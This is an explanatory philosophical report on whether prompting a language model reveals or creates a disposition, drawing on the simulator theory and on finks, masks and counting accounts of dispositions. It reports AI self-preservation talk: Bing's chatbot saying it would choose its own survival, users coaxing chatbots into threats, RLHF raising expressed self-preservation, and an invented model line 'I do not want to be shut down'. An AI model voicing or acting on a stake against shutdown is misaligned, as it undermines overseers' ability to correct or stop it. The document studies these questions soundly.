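# Whether prompting a language model reveals a disposition or creates one

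## The question and the language models it is about

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. A user gives it some text, called the prompt, and the program writes a continuation. Under different prompts, the same model will write as a patient tutor, a swindler or a robot pleading for its life. People often say that the prompt "revealed" something about the model, such as a hidden wish or a second personality, while others reply that the prompt created it.

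A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus, as a glass tends to break when struck. Safety testers examine language models mostly by prompting them, so much of what they report depends on whether prompting reveals dispositions or creates them. But on one influential account of what a language model is, both descriptions seem to fit every output equally well.

### How a model produces text

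A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. All the text on which the model bases its next prediction is its context: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define the model as a conditional probability distribution

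P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

where w₁ … wₙ is the context and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. For any context, in other words, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is" nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", and thousands of other tokens share what remains.

A neural network computes these probabilities using billions of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network over a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The weights stop changing when training ends, so a prompt changes the context but not the weights.

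A distribution is not yet text. To get text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again on the longer context. The probability of a whole reply r₁ … rₖ to a context c is therefore a product:

P(r₁ … rₖ | c) = P(r₁ | c) × P(r₂ | c, r₁) × … × P(rₖ | c, r₁ … rₖ₋₁)

The same prompt can thus lead to different replies on different runs. Each sampled token joins the context, so the model's own words shape what follows just as the user's words do. One unlikely word early on can change the rest of a reply.

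A model with only this training is a base model, which continues documents. If someone types a question, a base model may answer it, or it may add more questions, because exam papers list one question after another. To hold a conversation with a base model, as Shanahan and his co-authors describe, a prompter first writes a short description of one of the speakers, some sample dialogue, and a cue for the next line. The most plausible continuation is then a reply that suits that speaker.

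A post-trained model has been trained further on examples and by reinforcement learning, in which human raters or another model score its replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Public chatbots are post-trained, and they behave as assistants even when the prompt does little to set up that role. Post-training changes the model's weights, and therefore which replies are likely, but the model still takes in a context and returns a probability distribution over the next token.

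### The simulator theory

Early users of GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020, noticed that its output read little like that of a single speaker. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) described such models as generators of a "multiverse", in which each prompt has many branching continuations. On 2 September 2022, janus, a pseudonymous writer then working at the AI alignment startup Conjecture, published the long essay *Simulators* on the forum LessWrong. Most later discussion of the subject borrows its vocabulary from that essay.

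Earlier writers on AI safety had sorted possible AI systems into types such as agents, which pursue goals, and oracles, which answer questions truthfully. Janus argued that a base model belongs to none of these types. It will write a villain's plan and then the hero's plan to stop him, and it will give a wrong answer if the document looks like one that would contain a wrong answer. Janus proposed separating the model from the speakers in its output. In this account, the model is a simulator, a rule that continues any text in whatever way best fits the text so far. The speakers are simulacra, or characters, and goals and opinions belong to them.

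The essay's main analogy compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but when the student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not learned the material, because a better student passes under the same laws. Janus thought that people made this kind of mistake about GPT-3 all the time. They saw one character do badly and drew a conclusion about the model, and then somebody got a better result with a different prompt.

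A context seldom settles who is speaking. Three lines of dialogue could come from a novel, a chat log or a parody, and a good predictor has to spread its bets. One can write this as a weighted mixture:

P(x | c) = Σᵢ P(sᵢ | c) × P(x | sᵢ, c)

Here x is a continuation, the sᵢ are possible speakers, and P(sᵢ | c) is the weight of speaker i given the context c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two speakers, a composed assistant with weight 0.98 and a frightened robot with weight 0.02. The robot would plead for its life with probability 0.8 and the assistant with probability 0.001, so the chance of a plea is a little under 2 percent. Then a line is added to the context that the robot would produce with probability 0.5 and the assistant with probability 0.01. By Bayes' rule, the robot's weight rises to about one half, and the chance of a plea rises to about 40 percent. The new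 line has shifted weight from the assistant to the robot without changing either speaker.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the same idea with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it never chose one and its answers only ruled some objects out. (The effect disappears if the system can write notes hidden from the user and records an object at the start.) The researchers suggest that a character is like the object, in that the conversation narrows the range of possible characters but need not reduce it to one.

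The mixture is a way of describing the output. Shanahan and his co-authors explicitly decline to claim that the network contains a list of weighted characters, and one distribution can usually be split into speakers in many ways. Calling the network a "simulator" also does not imply that it re-enacts the mind of whoever wrote the text. For example, the best way for a network to predict the answer to a long multiplication in a textbook is to multiply, which does not require simulating the textbook's author.

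The theory also suits base models better than the chatbots most people use. Shanahan and his co-authors restrict their paper to base models and grant that further training may blur the line between simulator and character. Others have since applied the view to assistants. Examples are the essay *the void* (2025) and the persona selection model from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

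### What prompters report finding

The question arose among people who spent long hours prompting base models and described the outputs as discoveries. The blog essay *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, September 2022) quotes selectively from examples that janus had already chosen from many attempts with GPT-3. With the right prompts, characters in a story gradually realize that some fiction engine is writing them, and a few make fair guesses about what GPT-3 is. According to janus, this happens most often after the model has made a mistake, such as having a woman in a Victorian story take out a cell phone. The continuation then has to account for the phone, and it can do so by having her discover that her world is invented.

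In another of the essay's cases, GPT-3 would sometimes repeat one sentence over and over and then add, correctly, "This is an example of text produced by a transformer language model." GPT-3's training text included discussions of its predecessor GPT-2 that quoted GPT-2's endless loops as examples, so a loop followed by that remark was a pattern in the data. That pattern could explain the remark whether the loop revealed that the model knew what it was or created a context in which such a remark usually comes next.

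The habit of speaking of discoveries has spread to research papers. According to *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), the claim that language models can do something really means that "we have found an entity based on this model that can" do it, and the claim that they cannot only reports a failed search. The word "found" suggests that the entity existed before the search, but the person searching also wrote the prompt, which may have created it. People also still prompt base models. *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* reports on an experiment in which the DeepSeek v3.1 base model continued conversations between people and AI assistants, to see what idea of an assistant it had picked up from the internet.

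Threats and pleas for survival get the most attention. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and his co-authors trace such lines to the training text, which has many examples of people who fear death and science-fiction machines that fight to stay switched on. Post-training does not reliably remove such lines. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, which Shanahan and his co-authors cite, some forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

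The rest of this report uses an invented example in which one model, with one set of weights, writes "I do not want to be shut down" in three different conversations.

In the neutral transcript, the user asks only "What can you tell me about yourself?", and the model's answer includes the sentence. In the frightened-robot transcript, the user first tells the model to play a robot that is terrified of being switched off, and the model opens with the sentence. In the forty-turn transcript, the user gives no such instruction but wonders aloud whether the model has preferences. The model writes that it might, the user asks what they would be like, and the two gradually build up the idea of a being with something to lose before the sentence appears at the end.

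Most people would probably be quick to say that the neutral transcript shows something about the model and that the frightened-robot transcript shows that it can follow an instruction. They would disagree about the forty-turn transcript, partly because the model wrote half of the text that led up to the sentence.

### The argument that the distinction is empty

There is a short argument that this sorting rests on nothing. It has four premises.

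1. A language model is a function from contexts to probability distributions over continuations.
2. Training fixes that function before anyone prompts the model.
3. Every behavior a prompter sees comes from the value of the function at some context.
4. The function has a value only at a context, and nothing in it marks one context as the one where the model speaks for itself.

The first premise restates the definition of a language model, using the product rule to extend it from single tokens to whole replies. It holds for both base and post-trained models. The second premise holds as long as prompting doesn't change the weights, which it ordinarily doesn't. When a chatbot "remembers" a user from last week, its software has usually pasted stored notes into the context, and the first premise already covers that case.

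The third premise needs to account for chance. The function fixes the probability of "I do not want to be shut down" after a given context, but a random draw, rather than the function or the prompter, determines whether the sentence appears on a given run.

These three premises imply that a prompter creates nothing. Before anyone thought of writing the frightened-robot instruction, the model already had a definite probability of producing the sentence in response to it. The same is true of all forty turns of the long conversation. Similarly, a person who types 7 × 8 into a calculator does not make the answer 56. Some researchers explicitly accept this conclusion. According to *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024), all possible characters already exist in the model, and a prompt makes the model favor the suitable ones.

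That paper takes its framework from Shanahan and his co-authors, but they say that characters come into being only when the simulator runs. The disagreement is over the word "exist". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 2,000, there are roughly 10^9,398 possible contexts, and no computer stores the function's values at all of them. The weights determine those values, much as the rules of chess determine every game that anyone could play, and one can say that the unplayed games already exist or that they don't. The first half of the argument requires only that the weights determine the values, not that the characters already exist inside the network.

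The fourth premise supports the opposite view, that context creates everything a model says. *minimal prompt induction of self talk in base llms* observes that a language model never operates outside a conditional probability space, so it has no resting state to observe. Even an almost empty prompt is a context, which a base model will continue as some kind of document. The question in the neutral transcript is also a context, and it invites text in which somebody describes himself. If the frightened-robot instruction created the sentence in one conversation, then the question created it in the other in the same sense, because the sentence would not have appeared without that context.

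Every output is "revealed" in the sense that the weights had already determined it for that context, and "created" in the sense that it depends on the context. Both are true of all three transcripts, so neither word distinguishes one transcript from another.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. It draws support from the view of Shanahan and his co-authors that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of a base model. They argue that users who coax a chatbot into threats have shown that the model can support a nasty character, and have not uncovered an entity with its own agenda. However, this claim is about base models. Developers post-train a chatbot to answer as one particular assistant across a great many conversations, and someone could reasonably treat those conversations as the model's normal conditions. A defender of the argument will answer that the developers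 gave those conversations their special status, and that a plain question and forty turns of coaxing are both just inputs to the resulting function. It is not obvious that this answer is good enough, because the developers' choices shaped the weights.

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, because behaviors that all depend on some context can still differ in other ways. The sentence about shutdown might follow a tenth of all plain questions or one in a billion. The prompt that produces it might be six words long or six thousand, and might already contain the sentence. These are also facts about the function, and the argument omits them. It rules out distinguishing a revealed disposition from a created one by whether the behavior was available beforehand or whether a context brought it about, but leaves open distinguishing them by how likely the behavior was or how much the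 prompter had to supply.

The argument uses nothing specific to language models, so it applies to people too. A person's nervous system at a given moment determines how that person would respond to each of a vast number of situations, and nobody has ever observed a person in no situation at all. People still distinguish between an insult that brought out a temper a man already had and a month of torment that gave him one. Either that distinction is also empty, or it rests on something the four premises leave out.

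## What a disposition is, and how a test can alter the thing tested

Glasses, wires and lumps of sugar have dispositions too, and philosophers have argued for about a century over what it is to have one. Much of the debate is about tests that give the wrong answer, including tests that change the object being tested. These cases give an exact meaning to the claim that a test can create the response it finds. People who argue that the distinction between revealing and creating a disposition is empty overlook that meaning.

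### The simple conditional analysis

A sugar lump that never touches water is soluble all the same. Its solubility seems to concern what it would do, since it may never do anything. The simple conditional analysis turns this thought into a definition:

x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if s were to occur.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine explicitly held this view, and many others assumed it. Everyday words such as "fragile" don't specify a stimulus or a response, so the analysis has two steps. The first defines "fragile" as "disposed to break when struck", and the second replaces that phrase with "would break if struck".

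The word "would" marks a counterfactual conditional, a statement about what would happen in a situation that may never arise. On the usual account, "x would break if struck" is true if x breaks in all the possible situations where it is struck and that otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one.

If the simple analysis were correct, every response to a test would reveal a disposition. Suppose that someone strikes a glass and it breaks. No other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one itself, so it is true that the glass would break if struck, and the analysis then implies that the glass was disposed to break. Similarly, if a model wrote "I do not want to be shut down" after a prompt, it would have been disposed to write that after that prompt, whatever the prompt was. The standard objections to the analysis matter here because they distinguish responding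 to a test from having already had the disposition.

### Finks, masks and mimics

In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a machine he called an electro-fink. The machine detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. Current would therefore flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the simple analysis implies that the wire is live. But the wire is dead when nothing is touching it.

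Martin also described the machine on a reverse cycle, in which it makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live before the test, but no current would flow if anyone tested it. The machine is a removing fink on this cycle, because the test removes the disposition, and an installing fink on the original cycle, where the test creates it.

David Lewis argued in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that such machines are possible because many responses take time. Electrocution requires a certain power for a certain duration, and a fast circuit breaker can cut the current before that time has passed. The wire is disposed to deliver a deadly current, but it loses that disposition partway through the process. This answers the objection that a change at the instant of contact would be unlike any ordinary cause, while a later change would leave a moment in which the wire responded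 in the old way.

A mask blocks the response but leaves the disposition in place. Mark Johnston's example, from *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992), is a fragile glass cup with packing material inside it. The packing would save the cup from a blow by interrupting the process that leads to breaking, but the glass would be no tougher. Alexander Bird, in *Dispositions and Antidotes* (1998), called such things antidotes. A real antidote can save someone who has swallowed a poison, though the substance is still a poison.

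A mimic produces the response in something that lacks the disposition. In an example Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, yet it seems wrong to call it fragile. In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser repeats another example, an iron cooking pot with a grenade attached.

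Masks and mimics have rough counterparts among language models. A filter that deletes certain sentences before the user sees them masks the model's tendency to write them. A model told to repeat "I do not want to be shut down" is a mimic, since it will probably comply and would probably repeat the opposite sentence just as readily. The frightened-robot transcript is a less obvious case, but it may also be a mimic, since the user assigned the model the part of something that fears being switched off. A counterpart to the installing fink is harder to find. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so whether it can install a disposition depends on what has the disposition, which is the subject of the next section.

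### Lewis's repair

Lewis accepted that finks refute the simple analysis, but he thought that a more careful conditional could replace it. His version relies on the causal basis of a disposition, meaning the property of the object that joins with the stimulus to cause the response. In a glass, this is presumably some feature of its molecular structure. Finks work by supplying or removing the basis, so Lewis asked what the object would do if it kept the basis that it has now. Slightly simplified, his analysis is:

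x is disposed to give r to s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if s occurred and x kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r.

This gives the right answer for both of Martin's wires. The wire on the reverse cycle is live because it has a property that would make it carry current if the machine didn't remove that property. The other wire is dead because it has no such property until the machine supplies one.

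The unsimplified version also requires s and B together to be the complete cause of the response, as far as the object's own properties are concerned. Without that clause, a glass would count as fragile even if it had only half of what it takes to be fragile and would gain the other half on being struck. The forty-turn transcript may be a similar case, in which the model has part of the basis for the response and the conversation supplies the rest. On Lewis's analysis, an object with only part of the basis does not have the disposition.

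The word "intrinsic" also matters. An intrinsic property is one that a perfect copy of the object would share, whatever the copy's surroundings. Lewis imagined a sorcerer who is fond of a certain fragile glass and would cast a spell to toughen it the moment anyone struck it. The glass is an exact copy of the others from its production line, which are fragile, so it must be fragile too. The protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer. Lewis reasoned the same way about a weakling named Willie. People who bother Willie get hurt, but only because he has a very big brother, so the dangerous one is the brother.

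Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions* (2016), grants that the glass is fragile but denies that it is disposed to break when struck, since it is disposed to turn sturdy instead. He thinks that surroundings regularly help determine what a thing is disposed to do. A match in his kitchen is disposed to light, but an exact copy of it in a vacuum isn't. We can treat the surroundings as part of the stimulus, or say that the match and its surroundings together have the disposition. We face much the same choice with a language model and its context.

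Lewis's repair does not deal with masks and mimics. The packed cup keeps its molecular structure when struck but doesn't break. The styrofoam dish keeps the structure that produces the sound, and that structure helps to cause its destruction. Lewis replied that such cases concern the meanings of particular words. "Poison" means something closer to "disposed to kill if swallowed without its antidote". "Fragile" implies breaking by a certain direct and standard process, and the man who hates styrofoam destroys the dish in a different way. Other words, such as "lethal", don't imply such a process. HIV is called a lethal virus even though it kills mainly by weakening the body's defenses against other infections.

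If "fears being shut down" works like "fragile", the sentence in the three transcripts is a sign of fear only if it is produced in the right way, and following an instruction to act frightened is probably the wrong way. A company that only wants to know how often its customers will see the sentence can ignore how it is produced, just as doctors call HIV lethal regardless of how it leads to death.

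Few philosophers have found Lewis's reply sufficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it conflicts with his own argument about the sorcerer. If the packed cup is not disposed to break when struck, but an unpacked copy is, then two exact copies have different dispositions after all. In *Lewis's revised conditional analysis*, Busck Gundersen (2017) examined several defenses against masks and mimics and concluded that none would save the analysis, because some fail and the rest threaten to make Lewis's changes unnecessary.

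### Counting cases

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argued against dealing with masks by describing the test more exactly. For example, fragility might be defined as breaking when dropped on Earth, from one meter, onto a surface of a stated hardness, and so on, which would exclude packing material and sorcerers. Manley and Wasserman imagined a sturdy block of concrete with an "Achilles' heel" that breaks only if it lands on one particular corner, at the right angle and with the right force. If the definition specified that drop, the block would count as fragile. Similarly, a delicate glass that could survive only one kind of drop would not count as fragile if the definition specified that kind.

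Their alternative is to count:

x is disposed to give r when s occurs if and only if x would give r in some suitable proportion of s-cases.

An s-case is one fully specific way for the stimulus to occur, including everything that could affect the response. When dropped, the concrete block breaks in very few cases and the glass in a great many. Packing material and electro-finks are present in only some cases, so they don't change whether an object has the disposition. Unlike a single conditional, which is either true or false, the account also allows for degrees. One cup is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of cases.

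The account needs a way to measure proportions, because the number of possible drops is infinite and some may deserve more weight than others. Suppose that a cup breaks whenever it falls from more than half a meter. It breaks in half of all drops if their heights are spread evenly up to one meter, but the same cup breaks in 90 percent if they are spread evenly up to five meters. Manley and Wasserman let the context of the conversation partly settle what proportion is suitable. This is reasonable for cups, because people broadly agree about how cups get handled, but it is less clear who would settle the question for prompts.

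Chance causes another difficulty. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011), imagined an object with a 99 percent chance of breaking in every case where it is dropped. It is not strictly true in any of these cases that the object would break, so the proportion of cases in which it would break is zero, yet the object is plainly fragile. Vetter solves this by making the cases so specific that each one includes its own outcome. Each case is then an entire possible course of events with the object at its center, and the object breaks in 99 percent of them. One could instead count the cases in which it would *probably* break, but that would require two thresholds, one for the share of cases and another for the probability within each case.

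This choice matters for anything that samples its responses, as language models do. Suppose one model writes "I do not want to be shut down" in a tenth of its replies to every question about itself, while a second always writes it in reply to a tenth of those questions and never in reply to the others. If all the questions count equally, each model writes the sentence in 10 percent of its replies, so they are equally disposed to write it on Vetter's method. If we instead count the questions that are more likely than not to elicit the sentence, the first model scores zero and the second scores 10 percent.

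### Possibility, and stimuli that nobody specifies

A later paper, Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* (2014), drops the stimulus from the definition. On this account, a disposition is defined only by what the thing is disposed to do, and is closer to "can" than to "would if". Some dispositions have no obvious stimulus. A drainpipe may be disposed to leak, and a talkative person will talk in any situation. Others have too many stimuli, with little in common except that none is extreme. A glass may break when a spoon hits it, when a soprano sings to it or under steady pressure, and a fragile old chair may split when someone moves it to a warmer room. Vetter also points out that words such as "soluble" and "transmissible" have endings that mean "can", and that dictionaries define them that way.

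Steel bridges can break but are not fragile, so Vetter treats the possibility of breaking as a matter of degree. Champagne glasses can break more easily than tumblers, tumblers more easily than bricks, and bricks more easily than bridges. The conversation determines how easily an object must be able to break before people call it fragile. The comparison holds the object's intrinsic make-up fixed and lets its surroundings vary, so a champagne glass remains fragile in its packaging.

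Vetter describes two ways to rank possibilities. One is closeness, or how little would have to be different for the thing to happen. The other is proportion, or the share of relevant situations in which it happens. The two rankings can differ. If the concrete block is balanced on a ledge so that a slight nudge would drop it on its weak corner at the angle that would break it, its breaking is a close possibility, even though it would survive nearly every other fall. In later sections, closeness corresponds to whether some prompt can produce a behavior, and proportion to how many prompts do. Some ranking is essential for language models because a model ordinarily gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so it can write almost any sentence.

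Hájek argues that ordinary objects are enough to refute the simple analysis, without electro-finks. A fragile glass might have a small strong spot, covering perhaps a tenth of its surface. It is false that this glass would break if struck, because someone might strike it there. Another fragile glass might have a 90 percent chance of breaking wherever anyone strikes it. It might also survive, so it is false that it *would* break. Adding "probably" to the analysis solves only the second problem. In the first, the chance of breaking may be nearly zero on the strong spot and nearly one everywhere else, so we cannot say that the chance would be high if someone struck the glass.

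In Hájek's first example, the word "struck" leaves open where the blow lands, from what angle and how hard. "Asked about itself" leaves open even more, including the wording of the question, the system prompt and everything earlier in the conversation. The claim that a model is disposed to write the sentence when asked about itself is not definite until it is clear which ways of asking count, and for how much. The response also doesn't need to be likely. Hájek suggests that people can truthfully call rattlesnakes disposed to attack when provoked even if provoking one leads to an attack less than half the time, at least when comparing them with gentler snakes.

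Chance is also a problem for Lewis's analysis, which requires the stimulus and the basis to cause the response. A fragile glass may survive a blow by luck, in which case the blow and the basis have not caused it to break. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (Gebharter and Fischer, 2019) avoids this problem with a weaker requirement, defining a disposition as a causal structure in which bringing about the stimulus raises the probability of the response under certain circumstances. This definition suits a language model better, since a prompt only changes probabilities.

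### When a test creates the response

A response can depend on a stimulus even if the stimulus didn't create the basis for it. A fragile glass breaks when struck, but it was fragile before the strike. In Martin's example of an installing fink, touching a dead wire makes current flow by first giving the wire the property that carries the current. The argument that the distinction is empty missed this difference by inferring that every output is created from the fact that every output depends on its context.

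A test creates a response if it produces the basis of that response, and it reveals a disposition if the basis was already there and the test only triggered it. Schlosser's revision of Lewis's analysis similarly requires the stimulus and the basis to be independent of each other, except that they work together to bring about the response and may change or use up the basis in doing so. This rules out a stimulus that produces the basis just before the response.

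The definition also separates the insult from the month of torment. The man's outburst depends on how people treated him in both stories, but the insult triggered a basis for his temper that he already had, while the torment created that basis.

Lewis describes a glass that is fragile because of one structure, but a blow would instantly replace that structure with another that also makes it fragile. When struck, the glass breaks because of the new structure, so the break does not manifest the fragility it had before. Even when a thing already had a disposition, then, the response that seems to confirm it can come from a change the test made.

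An observer cannot tell from the response alone which of these happened. Martin's dead wire and an ordinary live wire both carry current when a conductor touches them. To tell them apart, the observer would have to examine the wire before touching it, unplug the machine, or test an exact copy of the wire somewhere else. Likewise, an observer cannot tell from the last line of the forty-turn transcript whether the conversation produced the basis for that line. The definition is also only as useful as our knowledge of the basis. Physicists can describe what makes a wire conduct, but a list of a language model's outputs doesn't identify the property that produces them.

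### Preferences that the question produces

Similarly, asking people which of two things they prefer appears to sometimes create a preference rather than reveal one they already had. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed evidence that people often form a preference only when they have to express one, and that the way they are asked influences which preference they form.

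The best-known evidence comes from experiments on preference reversal. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler describe one in *Anomalies: Preference Reversals* (1990). Participants considered two bets, an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. On average the safer bet pays about $3.56 and the riskier one about $4.44. When asked which bet they would rather play, 71 percent of participants chose the safer one. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 67 percent put a higher price on the riskier one. The two figures add up to 138 percent, so at least 38 percent of participants chose the safer bet but priced it lower.

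A common explanation is that people asked for a price have to answer in dollars, so they give more weight to the dollar amounts in the bets. Tversky and Thaler compare three views of preference to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says a pitch is nothing until he calls it. Tversky and Thaler think the evidence best fits the third view.

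The questions less clearly work as installing finks. Each participant may have had two dispositions all along, one to pick the safer bet when choosing and another to put a higher price on the riskier bet when selling. Both are stable enough for experimenters to predict the results. On this view, many participants lacked a single ranking of the bets that would guide both answers, which is what economists usually mean by a preference. The experiment revealed how people answer two kinds of question, and the only thing it might have created is the ranking that each answer seemed to express.

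An experimenter who asked only the first question would have reported that most people prefer the safer bet, and nothing in the answers would have looked wrong. The error came to light because a second question, which should have produced the same ranking, produced the opposite one. The same doubt applies to the neutral transcript. A model might write "I do not want to be shut down" after nearly every question about itself and still lack any state that would show up when shutdown was raised in another way. It would then have a disposition to write the sentence, but not the aversion a reader might infer from it.

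### The glass as a fixed function

The argument that the distinction is empty also applies to a glass. The laws of nature and the glass's present structure determine a function from the forces on the glass to what happens to it. *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions* (Friend, 2023) analyzes dispositions similarly, with an equation that makes the response a function of one or more stimuli. The manufacturer fixed the function before anyone struck the glass, and every break is a value of that function for some force. A glass is always under some force, if only its own weight and air pressure, and nothing in physics marks one of these forces as the one that shows what the glass is like in itself. By the same reasoning, neither "revealed" nor "created" would distinguish one break from another.

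But people do distinguish revealing a disposition from creating one. Someone who cools a rubber ball until it is brittle and then smashes it with a hammer has not shown that rubber balls are fragile. It was true beforehand that the ball would shatter if someone froze it and then hit it, so the outcome was available in the sense that the argument uses. Still, the freezing made the ball fragile, and the hammer triggered that fragility. A function from whole treatments to outcomes leaves out the ball's state between the freezing and the blow, and the distinction depends on that state.

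Things that differ inside can also have the same function. While the sorcerer is watching, his fragile glass survives every blow, and so does a steel cup. A record of blows and outcomes would not show which one is fragile. The argument's premises are therefore true of glasses and balls, but its conclusion doesn't follow. It also doesn't follow for language models from those premises alone.

The parallel is limited because freezing changes the ball, whereas forty turns of conversation change only the context. The conversation is like the freezing only if the context is part of the thing that has the disposition, rather than something that happens to it.

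A fragile object is one that breaks under a weak force. Physicists can measure that force, and people know roughly what forces a glass meets in a kitchen. Prompts have no agreed unit of strength, and the same chatbot may face a bored teenager, a lawyer and a team of safety testers in a single hour. Calling a model's tendency strong or weak therefore requires first choosing a scale and a range of conditions.

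Finally, a hammer blow doesn't specify the pattern of cracks, which depends largely on the glass, but a prompt can contain or describe the response itself. Using such a prompt is more like engraving the glass. If someone engraves a sentence on a glass, we don't conclude that the glass was disposed to produce it, because the same glass would have taken any other sentence equally well.

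## Which thing has the disposition: the weights, the conversation or the character

A conversation changes a language model's context but not its weights, so whether it can create a disposition depends on which thing has the disposition. People who say that "the model" fears shutdown may mean the weights, the weights together with one particular conversation, or the character who seems to be speaking. The same prompt can reveal a disposition in one of these and create a disposition in another.

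### The weights

If the weights have the disposition, prompting can't create one, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. But the disposition that a transcript reveals may be a response to a very specific kind of prompt. The frightened-robot transcript is evidence of how the model responds when a user tells it to act frightened, but hardly any evidence of what it writes when a user wants a contract summarized. It may mainly reveal a disposition to play whatever part the user assigns.

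Users also can't always tell which weights they are talking to. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that a company may process one message in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, and concludes that the lasting companion users seem to meet is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two running copies of one model are functional duplicates, so a change of machine need not interrupt anything. The same reply works for dispositions, since identical weights give identical probabilities. But Keeling and Street concede on Birch's behalf that the reply fails if the company sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a larger model. A tester who saw the sentence about shutdown halfway through such a conversation would not know which model's weights had the disposition to write it.

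### The weights together with the conversation

Let c be the conversation so far. Holding c fixed turns the model into a new function g, whose only input is x, the text that comes next:

g(x) = P(continuation | c, x)

Every added turn changes c and so gives a different g. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes the sentence about shutdown in 1 of every 1,000 replies to a plain question at the start of a conversation, and in 400 of every 1,000 when the same question follows forty turns of talk about preferences. Both rates are facts about the weights, but the forty turns have changed the conversation from one that would almost never yield the sentence into one that often would. They correspond to freezing the ball, and the question corresponds to the hammer.

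In a more ordinary case described by Keeling and Street, a user scolds an assistant for being condescending, and for the rest of the conversation the assistant is disposed to apologize profusely if the user catches it doing so again. The weights already had a tendency to continue this kind of conversation with an apology, but this conversation did not have the disposition until the user scolded the assistant.

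The game of twenty questions, in which the chatbot never settled on an object, shows that the prompter may not be the one who creates the disposition. Suppose that when the player gives up, the model would name a violin with probability 0.6 and a cello with probability 0.4. If it names the violin and the player then asks what the object was all along, it will almost certainly say the violin again, because that word is now in the context. The reply that seemed to reveal a secret object created a disposition to name it, and a random draw decided which object that would be. Shanahan and colleagues compare the chatbot to a performer in improvised theater rather than an actor who has studied a part. Something similar may have happened early in the forty-turn transcript, when the model wrote that it might have preferences. A different draw could have produced a denial, and the model would then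 have written the next thirty turns with that denial in its context.

Testers can investigate this kind of change more easily than a wire attached to an electro-fink, because they can copy a conversation exactly. They can copy it at the start and after ten, twenty, thirty and forty turns, and ask the plain question in several hundred separate copies from each point. If the sentence is already common at the start, the conversation only triggered it. If it becomes more common in later copies, the conversation was installing the disposition, and testers can see roughly when.

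The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people are talking to something of this sort. He considers abstract models and particular pieces of hardware, but prefers a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, using the prefix to leave open whether any of these are genuine. He compares this to *Severance*, a television series about office workers who have one set of memories at work and another at home. If he is right, the forty turns gave the user's interlocutor new properties, because that interlocutor exists only in the one conversation.

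Congdon objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of these exchanges and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. That may be a serious gap in an account of minds, but it matters less here because the probability of a given reply after forty turns doesn't depend on what the experience is like.

A disposition that depends on the earlier turns of a conversation normally lasts only as long as that conversation. A person tormented for a month still feels the effects afterward, but a user who opens a new chat gets the same weights without the earlier turns. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, discussing *the void*, calls current models "amnesiacs" for this reason. Products with saved memory are the exception. For a regular user of one, the disposition belongs to the weights plus a growing file of notes, and a long talk about preferences in March may still affect replies in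 June.

Further training can carry the effect of prompting into the weights. A company may train its next version on users' conversations, and published transcripts may end up in later models' training data. In a reply to *the void*, janus imagines base models that tend to play Bing's chatbot because they have learned from accounts of it. The people who drew threats out of that chatbot in 2023 revealed something about one set of weights and may also have helped create a tendency in later ones.

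### The character

A user who writes that a robot is terrified of being switched off makes this true of the robot, much as Conan Doyle made it true that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. When the robot then pleads for its life, the plea shows a trait of the character that the user gave it. The instruction doesn't specify most other traits, so if the user asks whether the robot likes music, the model will supply an answer that nobody had decided on.

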